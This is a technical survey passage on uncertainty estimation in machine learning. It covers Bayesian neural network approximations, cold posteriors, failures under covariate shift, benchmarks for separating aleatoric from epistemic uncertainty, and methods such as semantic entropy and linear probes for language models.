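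In theory, networks with two hidden layers can represent any continuous pattern of uncertainty with either approximation, but training did not find the right one. The standard deviation in the gap was often about a tenth of the Gaussian process's, and adding layers did not help. Even when Foong and colleagues started variational training from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly responsible. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), however, shows a three-layer network with independent weights that is clearly uncertain in the gap, though less so than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. According to *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), a decades-old form of the Laplace approximation also does far better than independent weights.

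The gaps matter when a learner uses uncertainty to choose its data. Foong and colleagues used a data set about ship engines with 14 inputs. Each method started with five random examples and then added the example with the highest variance, 50 times over. The table gives the error on test data, where a model that always predicts the average would score about 1:

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen by variance | One hidden layer: chosen at random | Four hidden layers: chosen by variance | Four hidden layers: chosen at random |
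|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (exact) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Independent weights | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing examples by variance cut the error by about two-thirds. With the approximations and one hidden layer, choosing by variance was much worse than choosing at random. The network with independent weights selected no examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data.

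Dropout's spread also stays the same if someone duplicates the whole data set, as Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This is because training minimizes the average loss per example, which duplication does not change. Suppose a coin lands heads in seven of ten tosses, and in 700 of 1,000 in a longer record. Starting from a flat prior, a Bayesian's standard deviation for the chance of heads falls from 0.13 to 0.014. A dropout network with fixed settings would have the same spread for both records.

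Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", and dropout uncertainty can fall with more data. Kendall and Gal's estimates fell when they added new photographs, because new examples change the trained weights in ways that copies do not. Foong and colleagues note that the Bayesian reading of dropout requires the penalty on large weights to shrink as the data grow. But a method that gives the same uncertainty for ten observations as for a thousand with the same proportions is a poor measure of ignorance.

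### Cold posteriors

A better approximation is useful only if the exact posterior predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found signs that it does not. They sampled networks from

posterior at temperature T ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T).

A temperature of T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. A lower temperature gives a *cold posterior*, which concentrates on the best-scoring networks as if every observation counted 1/T times. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, T = 0.1 reduces the posterior standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.045.

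If the prior and likelihood are right, no other temperature can predict better on average than T = 1. Yet a classifier of small photographs predicted best at temperatures below 0.1, and a classifier of film reviews did best at roughly 0.01 to 0.2. At T = 1, both did worse than a single ordinary network. Lowering the temperature makes the sampled networks agree more without any new evidence, which is a problem for measuring epistemic uncertainty.

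Wenzel and colleagues doubted that their sampling method caused the effect. The method matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on small networks with artificial data drawn from the networks' own prior, and T = 1 was best there. They suspected the prior, which gave every weight an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When they drew untrained networks from this prior, a typical one assigned most of the photographs to the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Changing the prior's standard deviation did not remove the effect.

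Laurence Aitchison proposed a different explanation, that cooling corrects a mistake in the likelihood. If the makers of a data set keep an image only when S people independently give it the same label, each label stands for S observations. The likelihood should then be p(y | x)^S, which is roughly what a temperature of 1/S produces. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*. They found no benefit from cooling on two curated image sets when they trained without *data augmentation*, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the images. When they simulated the labellers with a neural network, cooling helped only if they filtered the test images in the same way as the training images.

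Data augmentation explains more of the effect. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' photograph classifier without it, the benefit of cooling disappeared. Augmented copies of an image are not independent observations, so nobody knows exactly how to count them in a likelihood. But augmentation can't explain the effect Wenzel and colleagues found on film reviews, because they didn't use it there. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same kind of network for film reviews and got the best accuracy at T = 1. The results may differ partly because their prior had a variance of 1/40, while Wenzel and colleagues used a variance of 1.

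The prior could still cause the effect without augmentation. Noci and colleagues trained on random subsets of a dataset of house-number pictures that had shown no effect when used in full. Cooling helped, and it helped more with smaller subsets. The prior counts only once regardless of the number of examples, so a bad prior does the most damage when data are scarce. Noci and colleagues conclude that curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that these errors make cooling useful only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it fits the data too loosely.

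### Unfamiliar does not mean uncertain

Even exact inference with a sensible prior does not necessarily produce high epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a learner with only two theories, which make different predictions for every input. Once the data identify one of them, the learner has no epistemic uncertainty about any input, including those far from the data.

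They give a more realistic example with data from a repeating wave. A prior that allowed only repeating curves had about half the test error of a general-purpose prior (0.014 against 0.029). It was also confident far outside the data because it continued the wave indefinitely, and that confidence is correct if the wave does continue. The general-purpose prior was uncertain everywhere except near the data, so it detected unfamiliar inputs better even though it predicted worse. The common practice of judging Bayesian methods by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs therefore conflicts with choosing a prior that supports bold generalization.

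A neural network's design largely determines what its prior implies about such inputs. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks to rule out approximation errors. With the most common type of unit, uncertainty did not follow the density of the data. One network trained on handwritten digits was far more uncertain about a new digit than about a picture of clothing. D'Angelo and Henning chose the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing picture, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

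On average, Bayesian networks are slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often each method was less certain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture than about a familiar one. For photographs of other kinds of objects, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 85.7% and a deep ensemble 85.3%. For house numbers, they scored 88.1% and 85.3%, while a specialised detector reached 99.1%. The researchers used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the test does not show whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 training images or fewer. A posterior should help most when data is scarce, though a bad prior also has the most influence then.

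### When the exact average fails

Experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are the closest anyone has come to testing a true posterior on realistic networks. For the photograph classifier, Izmailov and colleagues used 40,960 training images and three independent runs. They discarded the first 50 networks from each run and kept the next 240, 720 in total. Each network took 70,248 steps, each using the whole training set. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with a few hundred in a normal run.

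On ordinary test data, the Bayesian average had better accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks, for both photographs and film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues then added 16 kinds of damage, including blur and noise, to the test photographs. The Bayesian average did worst of all the methods on these damaged photographs, and a single ordinary network beat it on the badly damaged ones.

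*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why Bayesian neural networks can do worse than ordinary ones under covariate shift, when the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same. The Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on undamaged photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was 44% accurate and the ordinary network was 69% accurate.

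The simplest case is a training set of handwritten digits whose corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the likelihood, and their posterior equals their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, each sampled network multiplies them by random weights drawn from the prior. For example, if the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1 and noise raises 100 corner pixels to 0.5, the input to each first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100 = 5.

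Ordinary training avoids this because it penalizes large weights. If a weight does not improve the fit, the penalty pushes it to zero, so the corners do not affect the trained network's predictions. A deep ensemble averages several such networks and is robust for the same reason.

Black corners are an extreme case of a general problem. If two pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. The same happens whenever a weighted sum of inputs never varies in training. Noise breaks such patterns, so it should do more harm than rotating or shifting an image, and it did in the experiments. With one type of network and prior, fog or a change in brightness reduced the Bayesian average's accuracy on digits to that of random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%.

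The Bayesian average's log-likelihood on damaged photographs was also poor, so its extra uncertainty did not make up for its errors. The prior gave too much weight to the possibility that a bright corner matters a great deal. Some disagreement among the averaged networks is still reasonable, because nothing in the data shows what a bright corner means. If a new scanner printed a warning in a corner that had always been black, every member of an ensemble would ignore it, and their predictions would not reflect that its meaning was unknown.

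Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a prior that keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of damage and made the Bayesian average competitive with ensembles, but the average was still worse than an ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. All these experiments used small networks.

### Moving the distribution off the weights

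No comparable experiment exists for large language models. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, consider a full posterior over such a model's weights "out of reach in realistic systems". The contributors include several researchers who developed Bayesian methods for neural networks, among them Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments. They also doubt that a posterior would measure the right uncertainty, because a language model predicts the next word, and its uncertainty about the wording can be high when the answer is clear or low when the answer is in doubt.

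They would leave the language models as they are and apply Bayes' rule in the software that directs them. This controller would keep probabilities for a few quantities that matter to the task, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. Suppose the controller gives the code a 60% chance of passing, and a safety checker then flags it. If the checker flags 10% of code that passes and 40% of code that fails, the probability of passing falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.16), or 27%. The controller would consult another tool only if the expected benefit exceeded the cost.

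With so few quantities, exact updating is easy and a person can inspect the prior. The likelihoods are harder to specify. The checker's error rates may change on unfamiliar code. Also, if a second checker runs on the same language model and repeats the first one's mistake, treating its warning as independent evidence would wrongly lower the probability to 9%. Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest, among other remedies, giving such evidence less than full weight, which is the opposite of what a cold posterior does. Their case rests on argument and worked examples, and they concede that simple prompting may be enough for short or low-stakes tasks.

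Bengio and colleagues would also replace the distribution over weights, but with one over explicit theories of the world. This would help most with the failure under distribution shift. A theory of handwritten digits need not include the corner pixels, and a prior that favours short descriptions penalizes any theory that adds a rule about them without fitting the data better. But there may be many such rules, so the theories that contain them could together still have enough probability to matter. The network that turns theories into answers could also make errors on unfamiliar inputs, even if the theories were sound.

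The prior would be easier to examine because a person can read a theory, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had to sample networks from their prior to find out what it implied. The choice of language would still affect each theory's weight. D'Angelo and Henning's example of two theories would also still apply, because once the data singled out one theory, the system would be confident everywhere, rightly or wrongly.

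Approximation would remain a problem with the objective that Bengio and colleagues propose. Its best solution is the correct posterior, but training may not find it, just as training did not find the right uncertainty in Foong and colleagues' deeper networks. This differs from the problem with shallow dropout networks, which cannot represent the right uncertainty in a gap however long they train.

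## Do the two estimates measure two different things?

Kirchhof and colleagues used a trick coin to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. They argue in ICLR Blogposts that definitions of aleatoric uncertainty do too. In one example, a learner can fit only straight lines, but the true relation is curved, so even with unlimited data its best line misses the curve at some inputs. This error is aleatoric if aleatoric uncertainty is defined as whatever remains with unlimited data. But if the term covers only the noise in the outcomes themselves, the error is epistemic, because a learner that could fit curves would avoid it.

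Choosing definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't guarantee that a system can estimate them separately. If the two estimates rise and fall together across inputs, they are *entangled*, and the second adds little to the first. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) uses two photographs to illustrate the problem. In one, an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the classifier, so the right response is to ask a person. In the other, something hides the object, and a person could do no better without a new photograph. A user with entangled estimates can't tell whether to ask a person or take a new photograph.

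### High correlations on photographs

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran the first large test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, comparing 19 methods on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). Twelve produce a second-order distribution, so the usual entropy formula can split their uncertainty. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that no existing method separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

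They expected some correlation, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and networks therefore learn less about them. To estimate how much, they compared disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a score based on the distance between an image's internal representation and those of the training images. They inferred that the high correlations came from the formula and not from the photographs.

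Neither argument is conclusive. The labellers' disagreement is an imperfect measure of noise and has many tied values, so 0.45 may be too low. A low correlation doesn't show that either score is accurate, since two sets of unrelated random scores would have a correlation near zero. Mucsányi and colleagues had tuned the distance score to detect image damage of one strength, and its advantage disappeared when they tested it on stronger damage.

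Part of the correlation comes from how the two estimates are calculated. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes scores on a scale of log-odds. If two networks give log-odds of −1 and 1, their probabilities are 27% and 73%, and the formula gives 0.84 bits of aleatoric and 0.16 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If their log-odds are 3 and 5, the probabilities are 95.3% and 99.3%, and the estimates fall to 0.17 and 0.013 bits. The log-odds differ by 2 in both cases, but both estimates are smaller when the networks are confident.

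*Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) reports the same link in an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10. On a test set of four-fifths new CIFAR-10 photographs and one-fifth pictures of house numbers, the average epistemic estimate rose steadily with the aleatoric one. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but their epistemic estimates were not systematically higher than those of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

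### True noise and true ignorance are also linked

de Jong and colleagues object that a high correlation between the estimates is not evidence of failure if the true quantities are correlated. Good estimates would then have to be correlated too.

We should expect this in general, because a learner learns less from noisy data. Suppose a learner with a flat prior tosses two coins 20 times each. One lands heads ten times and the other lands heads every time. The posterior variance of the chance of heads is 0.0109 for the first coin and 0.0019 for the second. By this measure, the learner is almost six times as uncertain about the noisier coin after the same number of tosses.

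Paplhám and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the frequency of each label as its true probability. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the noise in each image and the excess risk of a network's forecast. Networks trained on one label per image tend to be too confident about ambiguous images. If 60% of people choose "cat" and a network gives that label a probability of 95%, the noise is 0.97 bits and the excess risk is 0.80 bits. If everyone chooses "cat", the same forecast has no noise and an excess risk of only 0.07 bits.

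Much of the correlation that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could therefore be real. The comparison is inexact, because excess risk includes systematic errors that disagreement among networks does not measure. But these photographs are a poor test of separation, because even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties would rank them similarly.

Two of the other image collections that Paplhám and colleagues used are better tests, because the true risk and the excess risk differ clearly in them. They tested how well each method chose which images to leave unclassified when the user cares about both total error and avoidable error. If a method's two estimates are both informative, combining them should work much better than using one alone. For the typical method, the best combination was only 4% closer to the ideal than one estimate alone on one collection, and 9% closer on the other.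 This is stronger evidence of entanglement than a high correlation, because the second estimate added little where it should have helped.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues propose a different test, in which an epistemic estimate should respond to changes in ignorance but not in noise, and an aleatoric estimate should do the reverse. Each estimate must meet both conditions. Total uncertainty, for example, responds to both ignorance and noise, so it would pass a test that checked only whether an estimate responds to what it should.

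The first test varied the share of a data set used for training from 1% to 100%, which changes how much the networks can learn but not how noisy the labels are. The second used all the data and randomly swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate from the entropy formula fell as the data grew, as it should, and changed little with added noise until every label was random. The aleatoric estimate rose with noise, but it also rose with more data, when it should have stayed the same. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, too, only the epistemic estimate passed both tests.

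These results are compatible with the high correlations on ImageNet. The tests measure how the estimates respond when a whole data set changes, while Mucsányi and colleagues compared individual images. An estimate can respond correctly on average and still rank individual images badly. The noise test is also only approximate, because random labels make the data less informative and so increase the true epistemic uncertainty somewhat.

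### A benchmark with known answers

Wizgall and colleagues built a benchmark to compare both estimates with the truth at every input. It is based on posterior risk, the predictor's expected loss averaged over the functions that remain plausible given the data. They took the inputs from 13 real tables and replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. For each task, they drew a function from a known prior and added noise of a known size. They then used the same prior to work out which functions a perfect Bayesian would still consider plausible. Combining the 13 tables with three kinds of prior, four patterns of noise and two ways of choosing the training data gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each one ten times.

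Across the 17 methods tested, rank correlations with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric ones. The two best methods both use Gaussian processes, one directly on the inputs and the other on features learned by a neural network. DEUP, which trains a second model to predict errors, and an evidential network did worst. The ranking changed little with the prior or the noise, although methods did better when the prior resembled their assumptions. For instance, methods based on decision trees gained about four places when trees had generated the data.

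Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic part of posterior risk, which also includes the predictor's error. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that such estimates miss bias.

Because the benchmark supplies true values, it can show whether the two estimates are more closely linked than they should be:

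| Method | Correlation between the estimates | True correlation, counting only spread as epistemic | True correlation, counting the predictor's error too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision trees | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian process on inputs | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
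| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If epistemic uncertainty means spread, most methods come close to the true correlation of 0.42, and the deep ensemble's estimates are less correlated than that. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than earlier work suggested. If epistemic uncertainty also includes the predictor's error, every method in the table is too entangled. The benchmark covers only numerical predictions from small tables, so it cannot show how much of the correlation on ImageNet was real.

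The evidential trees reach a correlation of 1.00 because the method divides the aleatoric variance by a learned number ν to get the epistemic variance. If ν hardly varies across inputs, the two estimates must rank the inputs the same way. The training data also don't determine ν. A total variance of 12 splits into 6 aleatoric and 6 epistemic if ν = 1, or 9 aleatoric and 3 epistemic if ν = 3, and the method can fit the outcomes equally well with both splits.

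Low entanglement did not guarantee accuracy. The deep ensemble's two estimates were less correlated with each other than those of the two best methods, but they were further from the true values. Distance-preserving features raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1 for four methods that take their estimate from a single network, including DEUP and the evidential network, but made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

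### Does each estimate do its own job?

Christensen and colleagues tested the split on lung scans, scans of tumours behind the nose and photographs of the retina, with outlines from four or five experts for each image. If the split works, the aleatoric estimate should match the experts' disagreement better than the epistemic estimate does, and the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting unfamiliar images.

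The expected estimate performed better for most combinations of methods and tasks, most clearly for ensembles. There was still some entanglement, because for every method except ensembles, the way a model represents noise affected how well its epistemic estimate detected unfamiliar images, especially on lung scans. It should have no effect if the two estimates are separate. Christensen and colleagues warn that their score does not measure entanglement directly, because one estimate can also outperform the other for reasons that depend on the task.

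These results are more encouraging than those on ImageNet, where the formula's epistemic estimates were often not the best detectors. One possible reason is that Christensen and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, while Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks on ImageNet.

### Unfamiliar inputs are an imperfect test

Researchers often judge an epistemic estimate by how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Paplhám and colleagues show that even a perfect estimate of excess risk would not generally be the best detector. The best score for an input x is

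p(x among unfamiliar inputs) / p(x among familiar inputs),

which does not depend on the outcome to be predicted. A dog photographed with a new type of camera may be highly unfamiliar by this measure although the classifier recognises the dog easily. The best detector would flag the photograph, but a perfect epistemic estimate would not.

Choosing training data is a different task because the most useful new label is the one that most reduces the average error over all inputs. Suppose one label would cut the excess risk by 0.5 bits on a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and another would cut it by 0.05 bits on a group that makes up half of them. The first label would reduce the average by 0.005 bits and the second by 0.025 bits, so the second is better even if the model is much more wrong about the rarer group.

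The difference matters in practice. Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods separately by how well they identified excess risk, detected unfamiliar images and chose training data. On CIFAR-10, the excess-risk ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking for detecting images fairly similar to the training data, 0.04 with the ranking for detecting very different images, and 0.18 with the ranking for choosing data. On photographs of faces, its correlation with detection was higher, about 0.5 to 0.6. Choosing training data by the true excess risk was often no better than choosing at random.

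Wizgall and colleagues found that the result can also depend on the kind of unfamiliarity. They trained methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, then used the epistemic estimates to tell red wines from new white ones. Most red wines are far from the white training data, so distance alone almost separates the two. The methods' ranking on this task correlated at 0.78 with their ranking on the main benchmark. When the researchers kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, about 134 of each, the correlation fell to 0.28, or to about zero if they counted only the spread of plausible functions as epistemic uncertainty.

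| | Red wine scored higher than white, all wines | Red wine scored higher, equal distance | Typical estimate for red relative to white, equal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 97% | 67% | 1.49 |
| Gaussian process on inputs | 98% | 53% | 1.05 |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 98% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Distance alone | 98% | 54% | |

The remaining red wines combined measurements differently from the white ones, for example with less sulfur dioxide and higher acidity. In the tasks where the researchers could calculate the true spread exactly, it was 1.36 times as high for these red wines. The ensemble detected the increase, while the two best benchmark methods largely missed it. But among the white wines, the best methods followed the true spread much more closely than the ensemble did. A method can therefore estimate epistemic uncertainty well on familiar inputs and still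 miss one kind of unfamiliar input.

The wine test also provides some evidence that separating the two estimates is useful. Adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one made most of the neural networks worse at detecting red wine. For one version of the Laplace approximation, the detection rate fell from 98% to 74%. But this is a single small example, and the matched comparison uses few wines.

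### What a test of large models would need

Large language models differ from most of these systems because developers pretrain them on large amounts of text. De Jong and colleagues found that pretrained networks fine-tuned for a task behaved differently from networks trained from scratch. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports one case in which the strength of the correlation between a model's epistemic estimate and the amount of label noise was 0.985 with pretraining and 0.312 without it. Good results from small networks trained from scratch may therefore not apply to large language models.

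The ensemble experiment, which puts invented questions in the training data, would also work here if researchers varied noise and ignorance independently. For example, they could split the answers 50–50, 90–10 or 100–0 and show the model 2, 20 or 200 examples of each question. If they drew the answer frequencies from a known distribution, they could calculate the true noise and the remaining ignorance for every question, as Wizgall and colleagues did for their tables. They could then compare the correlation between the model's two estimates with the correlation between the true values, instead of with zero.

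Researchers should also check, question by question, whether the two estimates together predict the model's avoidable errors better than total uncertainty alone.

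## Can language models tell missing knowledge from open questions?

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can answer one question in countless ways. Most methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty therefore draw several answers from it and check how much they vary. The answers can vary for at least four reasons:

| Question | Possible answers | Why they vary |
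|---|---|---|
| Where in England was Judi Dench born? | "Yorkshire", "Cornwall", "London" | The model does not know |
| Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes? | "Metformin", "a sulfonylurea", "a DPP-4 inhibitor" | Several answers are right |
| What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word? | "Dyslexia", "an anagram" | The question is ambiguous |
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris", "The capital is Paris" | The wording differs |

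The question about mixed-up letters comes from Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, and the others come from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Certainty*. Only the variation in the answers about Judi Dench comes from missing knowledge, so a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high for that question and low for the other three.

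### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes the variation in wording:

1. Draw several answers to the question, for example ten.
2. Use a language model to check each pair, and group answers that imply each other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

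Ten equally likely wordings of "Paris" have an entropy of 3.32 bits if each counts as a different answer, but their semantic entropy is zero because they all mean the same thing. If six of ten answers about Judi Dench are Yorkshire, two are Cornwall and two are London, the semantic entropy is 1.37 bits.

Tomov and colleagues explain why this works when a question has one right answer. They define epistemic uncertainty as the excess logarithmic loss, as the error view does. With one right answer there is no noise, so the excess loss is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to that answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the right one at most 1/4, so its excess loss is at least two bits.

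Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot make this mistake often. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 bits, and on 80% of questions the model gives one answer a probability of at least 90%. Each confident error has a loss of at least 3.32 bits, so errors can make up at most 0.5 / (0.8 × 3.32), or 19%, of the confident answers.

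Both guarantees fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle and gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of one third each. Its excess loss is zero if those are the true frequencies of the answers, but 1.58 bits if only one of the answers is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation from the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish such cases.

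### Showing a model its earlier answers

Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterated prompting* in 2024 to get extra information from how a model responds to its own answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as repeating a question with the model's previous answers added to the prompt. If the model has learned that several medications are suitable, adding "metformin" should not change its next answer. If it has not learned where Judi Dench was born, adding "Cornwall" may make it more likely to answer "Cornwall" again.

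The score is the mutual information between successive answers. Suppose a model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50%. If the first answer has no effect on the second, the score is zero. If the model repeats its first answer 90% of the time, the score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Pair prediction relies on the same reasoning but trains a network on pairs of real answers. Iterated prompting instead uses an ordinary model and assumes that it reacts sensibly to the first answer.

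That assumption is doubtful. A model may repeat an answer only because text often repeats itself, or avoid repeating it because people expect variety. Papamarkou and colleagues also cite evidence that, as pretrained models read more examples, their predictions often violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian's forecasts always satisfy.

### Reading a model's activations

A model's internal activations might contain information that its answers do not. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on single *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model predicts one at a time. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many.

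Since nobody knows the true probabilities of the next token, they used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They collected tokens on which LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was uncertain. They labelled a token as knowable if a version with 30 or 65 billion parameters was almost certain, and as unknowable if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. They then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the small model's activations, to predict the label.

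On Wikipedia articles written after the models' training, the probe gave a randomly chosen knowable token a higher score than an unknowable one 93% to 94% of the time, compared with 54% for the small model's entropy alone. The same probe scored 79% to 88% on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and a question-and-answer site, so it had not merely memorised patterns in Wikipedia. But the researchers had left out the intermediate cases, and when they put these back, the probe's accuracy in one test fell from 85% to about 75%.

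The labels also wrongly count a token as unknowable when it depends on a fact that the larger model hasn't learned either, even though a reader could look the fact up. The probe is therefore trained to predict what a particular larger model can predict confidently, which is only part of what can be known.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither training nor a larger model at prediction time. They completed a copy of the text with one of the model's own guesses, put it before the original text, and checked whether the model became more certain. This separated the two kinds of token 68% to 71% of the time for LLaMA 7B, but only 61% for LLaMA 30B, and it was close to chance for the Pythia models. The method is also hard to rely on because it is sensitive to formatting. Even for LLaMA 7B, it almost stopped working when they removed the marker that separates documents.

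### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues compared these approaches on TriviaQA, whose questions they treat as having one right answer each, and on two sets of questions with several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often English Wikipedia supports each one. For a question about the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives 35%, 36% and 29%.

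The table shows how often the question with the higher uncertainty estimate in a pair also had the higher excess loss. Chance is 50%, and the ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The ensemble consists of three models from different developers.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* (several answers) | AmbigQA* (several answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 73–91% | 52–59% | 57–67% |
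| Iterated prompting | 69–90% | 53–60% | 56–66% |
| Linear probe | 65–75% | 57–65% | 56–59% |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 85–87% | 50–51% | 58–60% |

Every method did much worse when questions had several right answers, partly because of the target used to score them. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time, and "fuel" and "oxygen" 1% each, has an excess loss of 2.75 bits measured against the Wikipedia frequencies, although it never gives a wrong answer. The test therefore measures how closely a model matches those frequencies rather than whether it knows the components of the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues found similar frequencies in other large text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

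Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting any of the listed answers as correct. They scored each measure on how well it chose which answers to withhold, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. For the model Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy scored 0.64 on TriviaQA and 0.42 on the original AmbigQA, which contains many ambiguous questions, so it was less useful there but still better than chance. Iterated prompting scored 0.20 and 0.01. These results count heavily against iterated prompting because, according to Hamidieh and colleagues, its inventors had reported improvements mainly on questions with several right answers.

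Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used its output to adjust the uncertainty scores. One form of adjustment raised semantic entropy's score to 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.51 on AmbigQA. They attribute the improvement to information about ambiguity, but the true ambiguity labels helped less than the predicted ones, raising the scores only to 0.67 and 0.47. For iterated prompting on TriviaQA, the predicted labels raised the score from 0.20 to 0.57, while the true labels didn't change it. The classifier's inputs include uncertainty scores, so it probably adds information about errors as well as ambiguity.

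Ambiguous questions also affect uncertainty scores differently from questions with several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that several right answers raise the scores, whereas a model given an ambiguous question often picks one interpretation and answers confidently. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that several right answers hurt uncertainty measures more than ambiguous questions did. Researchers often call both cases aleatoric, but a correction that lowers the score for open questions would make users even less likely to notice an ambiguous one.

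### Comparing different models

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods miss consistent errors like this because they measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are correct.

Hamidieh and colleagues try to catch such errors by comparing models from different developers. They measure the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers, on a scale where 1 means identical, and calculate

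- self-inconsistency = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers,
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models, and
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-inconsistency.

If a model always gives the same answer, but that answer's average similarity to the group's answers is 0.2, the model's self-inconsistency is 0 and the disagreement is 0.8.

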